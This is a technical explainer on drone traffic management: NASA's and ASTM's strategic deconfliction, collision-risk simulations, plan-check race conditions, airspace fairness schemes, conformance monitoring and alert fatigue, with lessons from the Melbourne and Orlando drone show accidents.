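NASA tested strategic deconfliction before the ASTM standard existed, using an earlier system in which suppliers also exchanged planned blocks of airspace. *Strategic Deconfliction Performance* (Rios, Homola and colleagues, 2020) describes the results of Technical Capability Level 4, the last and most complex of NASA's four demonstrations. Teams in Nevada and Texas flew small drones over urban areas, and simulated drones made the airspace busier. The scenarios included a sudden storm, an emergency at a concert and the failure of a supplier.

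NASA analysed 327 ordinary flights from 23 test runs. Sixteen of them, all simulated, had unresolved conflicts, so just over 95% of the flights met the requirement. NASA's report gives the pass mark as 90% in one place and 95% in another, and the result meets both.

This success rate includes flights whose plans overlapped, because NASA also counted a flight as deconflicted if both operators had agreed to the overlap. The operators were then supposed to keep the drones apart by other means, probably with equipment on board. There were 208 such pairs, involving 185 flights, more than half of the total. The test is therefore better evidence that suppliers could exchange plans and reach agreements than that they could give every drone its own airspace.

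The agreements often involved little judgement. Many suppliers had taken shortcuts, such as accepting every request from a simulated aircraft or rejecting every request that concerned a real one. NASA considered this valid because it broke no rule. But someone reading the records later would see that two operators had agreed to share airspace, and could easily assume that one had considered whether it was safe.

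In seven of the eight unresolved conflicts, both flights belonged to the same supplier. Rios and colleagues suspected that some suppliers had checked their customers' plans against other suppliers' plans but had forgotten to check them against each other. They could not be sure because they had no access to the suppliers' algorithms. The version check in the later ASTM standard might not catch this mistake, since a supplier always knows the current version numbers of its own flights.

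NASA also tested whether ordinary flights would make way for urgent ones, such as police drones. Sixty-four ordinary flights overlapped the 21 priority flights when those were announced, and 15 still overlapped when the priority flights began. NASA called this part of the test inconclusive, partly because the priority flights usually started without the planned five minutes' notice.

In one of these cases, a real drone took off with a plan that overlapped a simulated flight, although the two had no agreement. Operators then learned that the airspace would close within a couple of minutes, and the simulated flight could leave only by descending through the real drone's blocks. The simulated flight seemed at first to have broken the rules, and only a reconstruction of the timeline showed that the real drone's operator had made the first mistake. Under F3548-21, the supplier should refuse to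 activate a plan like the real drone's where the regulator does not allow the overlap.

### How much collision risk this layer removes

ASTM estimates that strategic deconfliction makes midair collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely. *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, by Evans, Egorov and colleagues, found a reduction at the lower end of that range. Its simulations, by Airbus and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, showed about 99% fewer collisions between drones.

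The tests covered two kinds of traffic. In the simpler one, drones flew out and back at random over a square 25 kilometres across. The other was set in a five-kilometre square of Denver, where half the flights were deliveries from real warehouse locations and the rest included inspections of roads and railways. Traffic ranged from 100 to 600 departures an hour. Deconfliction reduced collisions by about 99% in both settings, and this percentage hardly changed as traffic grew. However, the number of collisions without deconfliction rose steeply with traffic, so the number that remained with it rose too.

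Collisions were too rare to count reliably, so Evans and colleagues estimated them by counting how often two drones came within 42.5 metres of each other and multiplying by 0.176, the proportion of such encounters that became collisions without deconfliction. This assumes that the proportion stays the same with deconfliction, which is plausible but hard to confirm. Every participating flight also started with a conflict-free plan, so the simulation excluded software mistakes like the ones NASA found. In *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, a summary from Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, Evans and Zanlongo note that the effects of weather and restricted airspace remain to be studied. Airbus was developing its own UTM software at the time, while the FAA helped to fund the Johns Hopkins work.

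The benefit depends heavily on how many operators take part. When only 75% of flights participated, it fell by a quarter in the simple setting and by 41% in Denver. Deconfliction would then remove about 74% of collisions in the simple setting and 58% in Denver, instead of 99%, leaving roughly 26 and 42 times as many collisions as with full participation. Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, because both drones in a pair have to declare their plans. If three-quarters of drones do so independently, both drones participate in only 56% of pairs.

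Xue, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, asked when planning alone is safe enough. Their answer depends on p, the probability that a flight departs from its plan:

p ≤ 2 × [1 − (1 − T ÷ C)^(1 ÷ (m(m − 1)))]

Here T is the highest acceptable collision risk, C is the risk without deconfliction, and m is the number of flights in a flight hour. If C is one in 10,000 and T is one in 10 million, then with five flights, no more than about one flight in 10,000 may leave its plan. With ten flights, the limit is about one in 45,000, because the number of pairs that could collide grows much faster than the number of flights.

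These limits are very hard to meet for drones that may spend 5% of their time outside their blocks. But the model is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that a single stray flight removes the protection from all the others. The exact thresholds are less useful than the general conclusion that good plans alone are not enough in busy airspace.

### Shared airspace around Dallas

On 30 July 2024, the FAA (2024) announced that it had authorized Wing and another delivery company, Zipline, to fly beyond visual line of sight in the same airspace near Dallas, using UTM services to keep their drones apart. This was the first time it had allowed more than one commercial operator to do so in shared airspace.

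In May 2025, Wing (2025) announced that its drones and those of Flytrex, a competitor, were regularly serving overlapping areas. The companies' software exchanged flight plans and adjusted routes automatically, and their staff did not have to coordinate with each other.

The best available figures are for January and February 2026, when Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace at Little Elm and Wylie, in the Dallas suburbs. According to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026), the companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, for more than 10 hours a day. In Wylie, one of Wing's bases is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operation. Daily flights rose by 215% between January and February, and the companies reported no conflicts.

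None of the published accounts defines "conflict". Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) repeats the companies' statement that the system deconflicted all operational intents. The service follows F3548-21, so this probably means that no two flights went ahead with plans that overlapped in space and time. DroneDJ (2026) reported "zero airspace incidents", a broader claim, because drones with conflict-free plans can still come dangerously close if one strays.

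If this reading is right, the system should produce zero by design, because suppliers are supposed to reject overlapping plans. It is good news that this worked every day between competing companies. But the companies did not publish more informative numbers, such as how many plans had to change, how long flights waited, how often drones left their blocks and how close they came to each other.

The traffic was also light compared with the simulations. Eight thousand deliveries over 31 days is about 260 a day, or roughly 26 an hour across both locations if spread over 10 hours. Evans and colleagues simulated at least 100 an hour in a single small part of Denver.

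### What people decide

People make most of their decisions about strategic deconfliction in advance. Regulators choose which flights have priority and whether flights of equal priority may overlap. Operators choose the margins around their routes, based on how accurately they think their drones can fly. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Xue and colleagues tested two limits on injuries to people on the ground, equivalent to 766 and 10 injuries a year for the same very busy traffic. Choosing between these limits is a political decision, though software can calculate whether an operation meets either one.

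Nobody routinely reviews the individual agreements. ASTM allows an operator's software to receive conflict notices and activate plans in place of a person. NASA was already aiming for this in 2018, when *UAS Traffic Management (UTM) Project Strategic Deconfliction* (Rios, 2018) recommended that operators negotiate with as little direct human interaction as possible, or none.

Rios did include some safeguards. Every supplier must calculate the same priorities from the same data, which would let an investigator repeat the calculation later. An early draft also required the system to be "transparent" to operators. The companies NASA consulted pointed out that this was undefined, so Rios replaced it with requirements for good documentation and for letting operators inspect decisions on request. An operator therefore has to ask to find out why its flight had to wait.

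This division of labour seems sensible for routine flights, because a person comparing lists of coordinates would be slower than software and probably make more mistakes. But it makes human oversight depend on the quality of the rules and on tests of the software that applies them. Some of those rules are still unsettled. ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* lists priority, negotiation and fairness among the subjects it will cover.

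Better rules will not help drones avoid an aircraft whose operator has declared nothing. F3548-21 does not cover drones outside the system, and it covers crewed aircraft only when someone has marked off the airspace those aircraft will use. If a helicopter pilot has not filed a plan, the DSS has no reference to return and no version number to check. The supplier will find no conflict, and the DSS will accept a drone flight plan that leads into the helicopter's path.

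## Deciding who gets the airspace when many flights replan at once

Because the DSS rejects plans based on outdated information, each newly accepted plan can force other suppliers to repeat their checks. This should rarely matter with a few dozen flights an hour, as around Dallas, but it does when one event displaces many flights at once. Jessen simulated this case at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre.

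### The Lincoln Laboratory experiment

The simulated city had two service suppliers and one DSS. Forty flights, divided between the suppliers, were planned for later departure. All 40 then needed new plans because of a new airspace restriction, such as might be imposed before a VIP's visit. The straying drone mentioned earlier was already in the air and had 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted. If it missed that limit, it might have to end its flight early.

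The suppliers' software looked for overlaps but did not search for new routes or negotiate. If nearby plans changed during a check, the supplier started again with the new information, up to five attempts in total. Jessen varied how quickly the 40 new plans arrived and how much slower one supplier's connection to the DSS was than the other's.

When the 40 plans arrived within 30 seconds, which Jessen describes as moderate demand, 95% of checks finished within the nearly half a minute mentioned earlier. A safety limit also has to hold for the flights whose checks take longer. Fitting the same 40 plans into a shorter period represents either more traffic or more automation, so operators could make the problem worse by replanning faster.

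The simulation ran on one computer with artificial network delays, so the exact times may not carry over to a real system. But the repeated checks result from the rule for accepting plans, so faster computers would make them less frequent without eliminating them.

### Why checks keep starting again

Programmers call this a race condition, meaning the outcome depends on which process finishes first. In Jessen's example, operator 1 submits a plan slightly before operator 2, and each uses a different supplier. Both suppliers fetch the existing plans and start checking. Supplier 2 finishes first, and the DSS accepts its plan. Supplier 1's information is now out of date, so it has to fetch the new plan and check again. Meanwhile, the DSS may accept yet another plan.

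A simple model shows how quickly this gets out of hand. It is only an illustration and not a result of Jessen's study. Suppose a check lasts s seconds and the DSS accepts rival plans nearby at random, at an average rate of r per second. The probability that at least one of them spoils the check is:

P = 1 − exp(−rs)

Forty plans in 30 seconds gives r = 1.33. A one-second check fails 74% of the time, and all five attempts fail about 22% of the time. All five fail 3% of the time if the check takes half a second, and 70% if it takes two seconds. The model is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that every accepted plan is close enough to matter. It also ignores that rivals' checks fail too, which would reduce r.

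In this model, a plan fails its check only because another flight's plan has already been accepted. The total number of accepted plans can therefore be high even while one flight's plans are repeatedly rejected.

### An advantage for the faster connection

Jessen's second finding concerns fairness. The DSS works on a first come, first served basis, but it treats the first supplier to finish its check and reach the DSS as first, so Operator 1 lost in the example above even though it had asked first.

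Jessen followed one of supplier 1's flights through repeated simulations. With the normal connections, its supplier rejected it every time. The flight's chances improved as Jessen slowed supplier 2's connection to the DSS, although its route did not overlap the rival flight's route. The two were linked only through other flights. For example, suppose plan A overlaps B, B overlaps C, and C overlaps D. If D is accepted first, it blocks C, which leaves room for B, and B then blocks A. If D arrives late, C can be accepted first and block B, which leaves room for A. The operator of A could not tell from D's plan alone how it led to the rejection.

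A supplier can therefore win airspace for its customers by moving its servers closer to the DSS. An attacker could take airspace from a supplier's customers by flooding the supplier's connection with network traffic. Suppliers that share airspace can also affect each other through the quality of their planning. Ramos González, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Impact assessment of the Strategic Planning performance in Shared U-space volumes*.

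In ordinary traffic, first come, first served favours operators who can plan far ahead. A farm inspector can book airspace the day before, while a delivery company has to wait for a customer to order. Carramiñana, Besada and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable U-Space Authorization Workflow enabling Fairness and Capacity Management*, simulated 16 operators filing plans 14 to 24 hours before take-off and 16 filing 4 to 14 hours before. The early group got 1.47 times as many flights approved. A sudden closure removes much of that advantage, because all the displaced operators have to reapply at the same time, and connection speed then matters more.

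### Nothing for a supervisor to notice

Every component in Jessen's experiment followed its rules. Both suppliers checked their plans as required, and the DSS rejected only plans based on outdated information. A person watching any one component would have seen no fault, even as the airborne drone ran out of time.

The usual safety figures would not have shown the problem either, because the accepted plans did not overlap. A count of conflicts like the one Flytrex and Wing published would still have been zero. Someone would have to compare records from all the suppliers to see how long each plan waited for a decision, how often its check restarted, and whether one supplier's customers lost more often than another's. Nobody could do this within the drone's 60 seconds, but a regulator could do it after a smaller surge, or in a simulation, and change the rules before a larger surge.

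### Priority for flights already in the air

Unlike the drone in the air, the 40 displaced flights could wait because they were still on the ground. The obvious remedy is to let the airborne drone go first. European rules already give priority to special operations, such as police and firefighting flights, but they treat all other flights as equals, including a delivery drone struggling against the wind, and serve them in order of submission.

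Moving the urgent drone into a higher priority group would solve only part of the problem. Priority determines which of two overlapping plans has to change, but a new plan can make the drone's check out of date even if it doesn't overlap the drone's route. The suppliers would also have to hold back routine submissions nearby until the urgent plan was accepted. Jessen plans to test ways of doing this.

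Software can rearrange traffic around an urgent flight quickly enough, at least in simpler settings. Mohapatra, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Priority-aware UAS Arrival Planning Framework for Multi-layer UTM*, studied drones approaching a landing pad through a funnel of rings with holding slots. Their method fixes a landing order that favours emergencies, then plans one drone at a time. It can update plans within operational time limits because it does not look for the best possible arrangement.

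Giving priority to airborne flights causes delays and detours for other flights. It could also reward poor planning, because an operator whose drones often stray from very tight plans would get priority more often than a competitor who had allowed for the wind. Regulators would need to track which operators used this priority and how often.

### Locks and queues

A lock would give one supplier the exclusive right to change plans in an area while it runs a check. No other supplier could change a plan during the check, so it would not have to be repeated. But every other supplier would have to wait, including those whose flights were nowhere near the conflict. If the supplier's software crashed while it held the lock, the area would stay locked unless the lock expired automatically.

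*A Physics-Informed Fixed Skyroad Model for Continuous UAS Traffic Management (C-UTM)* (2025) applies time-limited locks to the airspace itself, assigning each corridor to a single drone, first come, first served. Expiry is riskier with a corridor than with records, because the drone may still be in the corridor when its time runs out.

*Model Predictive Supervisory Control for Hierarchical and Distributed UAS Traffic Management* (Loures, Raffo and Pena, 2026) describes a system in which a central layer tracks which corridors and junctions are in use and broadcasts a list of forbidden moves. Each drone then picks the best move that is still allowed. Two drones cannot claim the same corridor as long as all drones have the same up-to-date list. Jessen's experiment shows that this condition may be hard to meet when some connections are slower than others. Locks also don't solve the fairness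 problem if the fastest supplier always gets the lock first.

Carramiñana and colleagues propose a queue with a fixed decision time, which deals with this better. Operators submit plans as before, but suppliers do not approve them immediately. The list of competing plans that a flight has to avoid closes at a set time before take-off, except to special operations. The operator then has a short period to change its plan without new competing plans appearing, which removes most of the race. In the meantime, the supplier can tell the operator how likely approval is.

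The scheme also limits how many simultaneous flights each operator can put in the high-priority queue. The simulated airspace could hold 100 flights at once and had 32 operators, so each got about three high-priority places. The limit cut the early filers' advantage from 1.47 to 1.25 with little change in total approvals. In a second test, small operators, with 100 flights each, had an approval rate 1.23 times that of large operators, with 400 each.

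That second result may be unfair, since a large operator's customers may need their parcels just as much. Equal shares per operator would also tempt a large company to register as several small ones. Operators would face uncertainty for longer under the scheme, and European rules would have to change because they call for an immediate decision in normal cases. The rules may change, since Unmanned Airspace reports that ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation provider, is leading RAXUS, a European project that aims to replace first come, first served with a model based on fairness.

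A fixed decision time would relieve most of the pressure on the 40 flights on the ground, but it would not directly help the one in the air, which would still need priority.

### Negotiation and spare capacity

Operators could also agree among themselves who should move. Carramiñana and colleagues want operators to make the final decision about changes to their own plans, because only they know which delays a mission can tolerate. This is reasonable hours before take-off, but with 60 seconds left, computer programs would almost certainly do the negotiating. Many of the programs in NASA's field tests simply accepted or rejected every request of a certain kind.

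Drones could save time by negotiating directly with each other by radio. But as Sabet points out, current traffic concepts do not define the channel, the message format, how recent the information must be or how a drone should prove its identity. Bargaining would also favor operators whose drones are on the ground, because they lose little by refusing an offer, while an operator whose drone is about to run out of time has to accept almost anything.

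If regulators kept some airspace free for diverted flights, there would be less to negotiate, but the reserve would be empty on most days and someone would have to decide who may use it. More accurate planning could offset some of the lost airspace. In *Leveraging UAV Autonomy for Minimum 4D Flight Authorization Volumes*, Vitale, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) predicted where a self-flying drone would be at each moment and fitted its reserved blocks of airspace to the prediction. This reserved 17.3% less airspace than a fixed rule for a straight flight and 25.1% less for a circular one. In 10,000 simulated runs of one stretch of the straight flight, only about 0.08% of the paths went outside the reserved block. However, the simulated disturbances followed the same statistical pattern as the prediction, and real gusts may not.

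Fixed lanes are another way to organize a reserve, and they make conflicts easier to compute. Their drawbacks are longer routes and frequent turns, according to *Declarative Problem Solving in UAM Strategic Deconfliction* (Sterlicchio, Oddi and colleagues, 2026). An operator whose customers live far from a lane would be more affected by these drawbacks than its competitors.

### Auctions and tokens

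An auction gives airspace to the flights that value it most. The difficulty is that operators have a reason to exaggerate. Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026), in *Paying for Space*, adapted a classic solution, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Each operator reports how costly various changes to its flight would be, and a central planner chooses the arrangement with the lowest total cost. Each operator then pays for the harm its presence causes:

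payment = (others' total cost with this operator) − (others' total cost without it)

If making room for one drone forces its rivals into detours that cost them $5, its operator pays $5. An operator that exaggerates the value of its flight could end up paying more for airspace than the airspace is worth to it, so no operator can gain by lying in the exact version of the mechanism.

The exact auction is too hard to compute for this problem, so Chakrabarti and Dixit approximated it. Even then, central planning took 147 seconds for three aircraft, 347 for four and 924 for five, so a drone with 60 seconds left could not wait for even the three-aircraft auction. The auction requires N² + 2N + 2 optimizations for N aircraft, or 37 for five and 1,682 for 40, and each one gets harder as N grows.

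The approximation also weakens the protection against lying. When one operator exaggerated its costs a hundredfold in 70 simulated runs, it was worse off on average but gained in some runs. Even if everyone tells the truth, an auction favours rich operators, so a supermarket could outbid a small clinic.

*A Fair and Congestion-Aware Flight Authorization Framework for Unmanned Traffic Management* (2025), from the same Madrid research centre as Carramiñana and colleagues, replaces money with tokens. Operators choose a priority class for each flight and spend tokens to enter it. Without this limit, every operator would declare every flight urgent. A flight that occupies more airspace for longer requires more tokens, and unused tokens expire so operators cannot hoard them.

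Authorities hand out tokens in advance, so suppliers can decide on individual flights without a central auction. This is much faster, and it gives people a clear role because they choose how many tokens each operator gets. Any argument about fairness is then about that allocation. An operator that has spent its tokens before a sudden closure may be last in the queue.

### Control from above

In hierarchical control, suppliers keep scheduling individual flights while an authority steers overall traffic. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (Wu, Weitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by simulating tolls on an air taxi network with seven landing sites in Los Angeles. Operators chose routes and departure times to minimize their own costs, and the authority adjusted the tolls to spread out the flights. Congestion,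 measured as the number of flights above capacity, fell by 25.7% to 39.8% in the first set of tests.

Wu and colleagues also added unscheduled flights, such as air ambulances, which always got the shortest route while other flights had to reschedule. Congestion rose but stayed lower than it would have been without tolls.

To make the calculation manageable, Wu and colleagues used a neural network to estimate how operators' costs would respond to the tolls. When the authority could set tolls everywhere, the estimates were off by as much as 43%. Limiting tolls to the five busiest routes and three busiest landing sites reduced the error to about 5% or less, but it places the burden on operators who serve those places. Because the tolls are based on earlier days' traffic, they can ease the afternoon peak but cannot respond to a closure that was just announced.

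A central scheduler could decide the order in which displaced flights depart, but the number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of flights. Seven flights can depart in 5,040 orders, as Hemmati, Ayalew and colleagues (2025) note in *Conflict-Free Flight Scheduling Using Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing for Urban Air Mobility*. In their small-scale simulation, the average delay nearly doubled as the number of aircraft rose from four to seven, and the difference between good and bad orders also grew. For 40 flights, a scheduler would have to settle for a reasonably good order. It would also need a definition of "good", because the order with the least total delay might make one company's customers do nearly all the waiting.

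Europe has begun testing central traffic balancing with real drones. In December 2025, four operators flew tests in A Coruña, Spain, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SPATIO researchers validate U-space dynamic capacity management procedures*. The system looked for places where too many flights would create a collision risk or disturb people on the ground, then applied measures from a list that people had prepared.

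## Detecting a flight that has left its plan

Queues, tokens and auctions all depend on drones flying the plans their operators receive. Gusts, faulty equipment and mistakes in loading a route can take a drone off its plan, and conformance monitoring is supposed to detect when this has happened.

### From position report to alert

The drone estimates its position, usually from satellite signals, and reports it over the data network. The supplier's software checks whether the drone is inside one of the blocks in its plan and whether that block's time window is open. A drone that follows its route can still fail this check by being late. The time window matters because another flight may have reserved the same airspace for the next few minutes.

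ASTM also allows the supplier to accept the operator's or the drone's own report of whether the flight is conforming. In both arrangements, the result depends on the drone's estimate of its position. If a faulty receiver puts the drone 100 metres from its true location, the flight may still look normal to the supplier.

ASTM's definition of conformance has no tolerance, so a drone one metre outside its block has left its plan. Operators build in tolerance beforehand through the margins around the route. The monitor's designer must also decide whether a single report from outside the block is enough to raise an alert. Suppose reports arrive once a second and one in 100 wrongly places the drone outside. Alerting on every such report would produce 36 false alerts per flight hour. Waiting for three in a row would cut this to about one every 280 flight hours if the errors were independent. Satellite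 positioning errors tend to last for many seconds, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting would also mean that a drone veering off sideways at 15 metres per second would be 30 to 45 metres outside its block before the alert.

Once the software classifies the drone as off its plan, it alerts the operator and sends a notice to the other suppliers with flights nearby. The notice includes new blocks showing where the drone will probably go. These may follow a specific route, or cover a broad area if the route is unknown. A drone flying at 15 metres per second in an unknown direction could be anywhere within 900 metres after a minute, an area of about 2.5 square kilometres. One off-plan drone can therefore trigger notices for many flights that are following their own plans.

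These notices only provide information. ASTM's standard covers planning and information sharing, and leaves operators and their equipment to avoid the stray drone.

Live monitoring is also a separate role that a supplier does not have to offer. A supplier that provides strategic deconfliction, however, must track how well each operator's flights keep to their plans over time, which is how to tell whether the operator meets the 95% requirement. The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on a field test of these services, listed this longer-term check among the parts of the standard that still needed work.

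### Accepted, activated, nonconforming, contingent

A plan's state tells other suppliers how far they can rely on it.

| State | Meaning | Time limit | What the supplier's software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan has passed its checks but the flight has not begun | The plan's start and end times | Checks again for conflicts before activation |
| Activated | The drone may fly the plan | The time window of each block | Compares the flight with the plan, if the supplier offers live monitoring |
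| Nonconforming | The drone has left its plan, but the operator may still recover it | 60 seconds in Jessen's simulation | Alerts the operator and shares the drone's expected path |
| Contingent | The operator has given up on the plan and is following an emergency procedure | Until the flight ends | Keeps sharing the expected path |

A nonconforming flight can become activated again only after its supplier has checked the plan against everyone else's current plans. This is why slow plan checks were so dangerous for Jessen's straying drone.

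A person would also have to notice the alert, understand it and act within that drone's 60 seconds. The slowest operators in the FAA's Pilot Program took twice as long.

Nonconforming and contingent plans are allowed to overlap other flights, since an operator that has lost control of a drone cannot guarantee it will avoid them. A supplier could abuse this exemption by declaring a plan nonconforming from the start and skipping deconfliction. An automated InterUSS test checks that the DSS refuses such a plan.

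### Why most alerts may not matter

Even a good monitor can produce mostly useless alerts, because dangerous deviations are rare. The share of alerts that matter is:

share = (d × c) ÷ [(d × c) + f × (1 − d)]

Here d is the proportion of flights that have a deviation someone needs to act on, c is the proportion of those flights that the monitor catches, and f is the proportion of other flights that set off an alert.

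In a hypothetical example, a company makes 1,000 flights a day, one of which deviates dangerously from its plan. Its monitor catches 99% of such deviations.

| Other flights that set off an alert | Unimportant alerts per day | Share of alerts that matter |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 33% |
| 0.02% | 0.2 | 83% |

If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of ordinary flights, only about one alert in 21 points to a dangerous deviation. That share would be the same at a company ten times the size, but its supervisors would get 210 alerts a day, or about one every three minutes over ten hours. If better drones made dangerous deviations ten times rarer and nothing else changed, only about one alert in 200 would point to one. As drones get safer, the monitor therefore needs to become more precise, or supervisors will learn from experience to assume that alerts are false.

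Many of the unimportant alerts would be correct. A drone that only just meets the 95% requirement, straying for 10 seconds at a time, sets off 18 alerts per flight hour. Someone supervising 40 such drones would get an alert every five seconds. No one could keep up with that, so operators have a strong reason to reserve larger blocks than the rule requires, which leaves less airspace for everyone else.

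### Grouping, ranking and silencing alerts

Ley and Carnaroli (2026) note in *Building Safer Drone Operations* that FAA-sponsored research has identified alert fatigue, in which people stop reacting to frequent warnings, as a risk in busy drone corridors. The obvious remedy is to show operators fewer alerts. Ley and Carnaroli describe new control stations that rank alerts and hold back the less important ones when the operator is busy, but they report no test of whether this works.

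Some experimental evidence supports shorter alerts. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 90-second recordings of simulated search missions to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. In some recordings, two drones changed their behaviour at about the same time. When the display gave only the event and the drone's response, 64% of the workers understood both changes, compared with 48% when it gave detailed explanations. But each worker saw only one of five recordings, so roughly 16 workers saw each, and the difference is only two or three people.

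The same experiment shows a more serious risk of ranking. The display gave detailed explanations only when a drone's software had low confidence in its own decision, so it left out the detail when the software was confidently wrong. In one recording, a drone wrongly reported mist with high confidence, so the display showed only the short explanation. Only two of the seven experts noticed the mistake. In another recording, a drone mistook an object for a person, and five of the seven experts believed it.

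An alert with a specific instruction worked much better. When one drone could not land safely by itself, the screen showed a blinking icon and the words "Needs Manual control". Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over.

### The Melbourne drone show

ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm* (2025), the final report by Australia's transport safety investigators, reports that a company launched 500 drones for a show over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour in July 2023 and lost 427 of them in the water. The alert system ranked its alerts in a way that looked sensible, but it failed during the emergency. A drone show is simpler than drone traffic management because one company plans every flight and launches all the drones together. But its software also compares planned and actual positions, with much tighter tolerances.

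The control software sorted alerts about individual drones by colour. Red alerts required the pilot to act immediately, orange ones meant a drone was already returning automatically, and blue ones were for information. A drone more than 0.8 metres from its planned position triggered a blue alert. This was reasonable for a single drone, which would usually correct itself. But the drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and could not sense each other, so two neighbours that each drifted 0.8 metres towards the other could collide.

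Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 had alerts for being out of position. Another 78 got alerts over the next 30 seconds. The swarm then moved off towards the show area on schedule, and within half a minute more than half the drones had alerts. The shared cause was wind above the manufacturer's limit of 8 metres per second, which later reached 18.5 metres per second.

The software had calculated the wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speed, and displayed it in a corner of the screen throughout. It raised no alert when the wind exceeded the limit. A recent update had added the display, and neither pilot knew it existed. The pilot in command said afterwards that they would probably have ended the show if they had known the wind speed.

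Silencing low-priority alerts would have made this worse, because the blue alerts were the earliest sign of trouble. Grouping them into a single message that 45 drones were out of position in wind above the limit would have warned the pilots about half a minute before the swarm left the launch site. An alert's priority therefore has to depend on how many drones trigger it at once, since an ordinary gust may cause one drone to drift, but 45 drifting together probably share a cause. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alert, which the manufacturer said was technically possible.

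### The Orlando drone show

In Melbourne, the monitor detected the problem but presented it badly. At a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando on 21 December 2024, the pre-flight indicators gave the crew little reason to suspect a problem. Weather was probably not the cause, as a nearby airport reported clear skies and light wind.

*Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, from the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes the last minutes before take-off. Sky Elements, the company running the show, had laid out 500 drones in a grid, and about five of them did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the show, then restarted all of them. Afterwards everything showed green except two drones, which the crew removed.

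The drones did not rise in even layers as they should have. As they moved towards the show's first picture, some collided and fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. The boy needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

Investigators initially found that nobody had sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths. The preliminary report does not explain exactly what the green indicator meant. Either the indicator did not cover this file, or the check was faulty. The indicator probably showed that the drones were connected and able to fly, which the crew could easily take to mean that they were ready for this particular show.

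The NTSB published its final conclusions in September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's report, says the probable cause was the pilot's failure to centre the show over the drones' actual position. The centre was about five metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed on the way up. After a correction to the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones had the new position. This did no harm if the other two were the ones the crew removed. WDBO does not mention the unsent file, so it is unclear how much weight investigators still give it.

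The crew had also entered the show's heading wrongly, rotating everything by about seven degrees. A rotation moves drones farther the farther they are from the centre. At 150 metres, seven degrees moves a drone about 18 metres, which is how far WDBO says the show moved towards the spectators. The geofence was also too close to the spectators. Sky Elements had reduced its standard margin to one metre 12 days earlier, but the pilot had not updated the laptop, so the show used a margin of five metres. The larger margin let drones stray farther before the software would intervene.

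### A monitor can only check against the plan it has

These mistakes differ in how a monitor could catch them. If a drone has an old flight path, or none, and the monitor has the right one, the drone's position will differ from the monitor's path soon after take-off. That may be too late for drones flying a metre or two apart, so comparing the files on the ground is better. In Melbourne, the pilot confirmed before launch that all 500 drones had received the show.

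A wrong centre or heading is harder to catch because the drones and the monitor may both be using it. Every drone could then follow its path exactly, inside a misplaced geofence, and the monitor would find nothing wrong. UTM has the same weakness. If an operator enters the wrong delivery address, the supplier will reserve a route to it, the drone will fly there, and every position report will match the plan.

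Catching such a mistake takes information from outside the plan. The Orlando drones could measure their own positions while standing in their grid, so software could have compared that grid with the planned one before take-off. A second person could also have measured the distance to the audience. Sky Elements had no formal process for independently checking these settings. It has since told the NTSB that a chief pilot or second-in-command must verify the set-up before each show.

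The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, a form for reviewing traffic services, requires suppliers that offer conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted automated test system. Such a test can show that the software detects when a drone leaves its plan, but not that future plans will be correct.

### When stopping is dangerous

After the collisions in Orlando, the pilot watched the remaining drones and let the show continue. Pausing took several steps, and the crew would then have had to recover hundreds of drones from the middle of their flight paths. The pilot judged this more dangerous for the audience than letting the drones finish. The rest landed without further incident, which is consistent with that judgement but does not prove it, since nobody knows what would have happened after a pause.

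The Melbourne pilot tried to stop the drones. The first command to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to send it to. The second reached the swarm five seconds later, but the motors were not powerful enough to hold the drones in place against the wind. The display still showed most of them in the hold mode the pilot had ordered when the control station lost contact with them, although many were sinking towards the harbour.

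The other commands were not much better. Sending the whole swarm home would probably have caused collisions, because the drones could not avoid each other, and shutting off the motors would have dropped them wherever they were. The best time to stop had been before the swarm moved out over the water, but the launch sequence continued automatically unless someone intervened. The company has since added several points at which the crew must decide whether to go on, while stopping is still fairly safe. That decision is much easier for a pilot than diagnosing hundreds of alerts in flight.

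An easily activated stop control has its own risks. In March 2025, a drone preparing for a demonstration near Coventry, England, shut down in flight and crashed into woodland. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, found that a second pilot's controller had been set to "disarm" since before take-off. The two pilots' controls had gone out of sync, and a software bug then allowed the forgotten setting to shut down the drone while it was flying normally.

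## Avoiding collisions in the last seconds, and who has authority

A drone that follows its flight plan can still meet a helicopter whose pilot never filed one. Conformance monitoring gives no warning of this, so the only remaining protection is to detect and avoid the other aircraft. Airliners have had an automatic system for this, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), since the 1990s. Drones cannot use it unchanged, but its history shows what can happen when a person and a machine give opposite instructions half a minute before a possible collision.

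### How TCAS works

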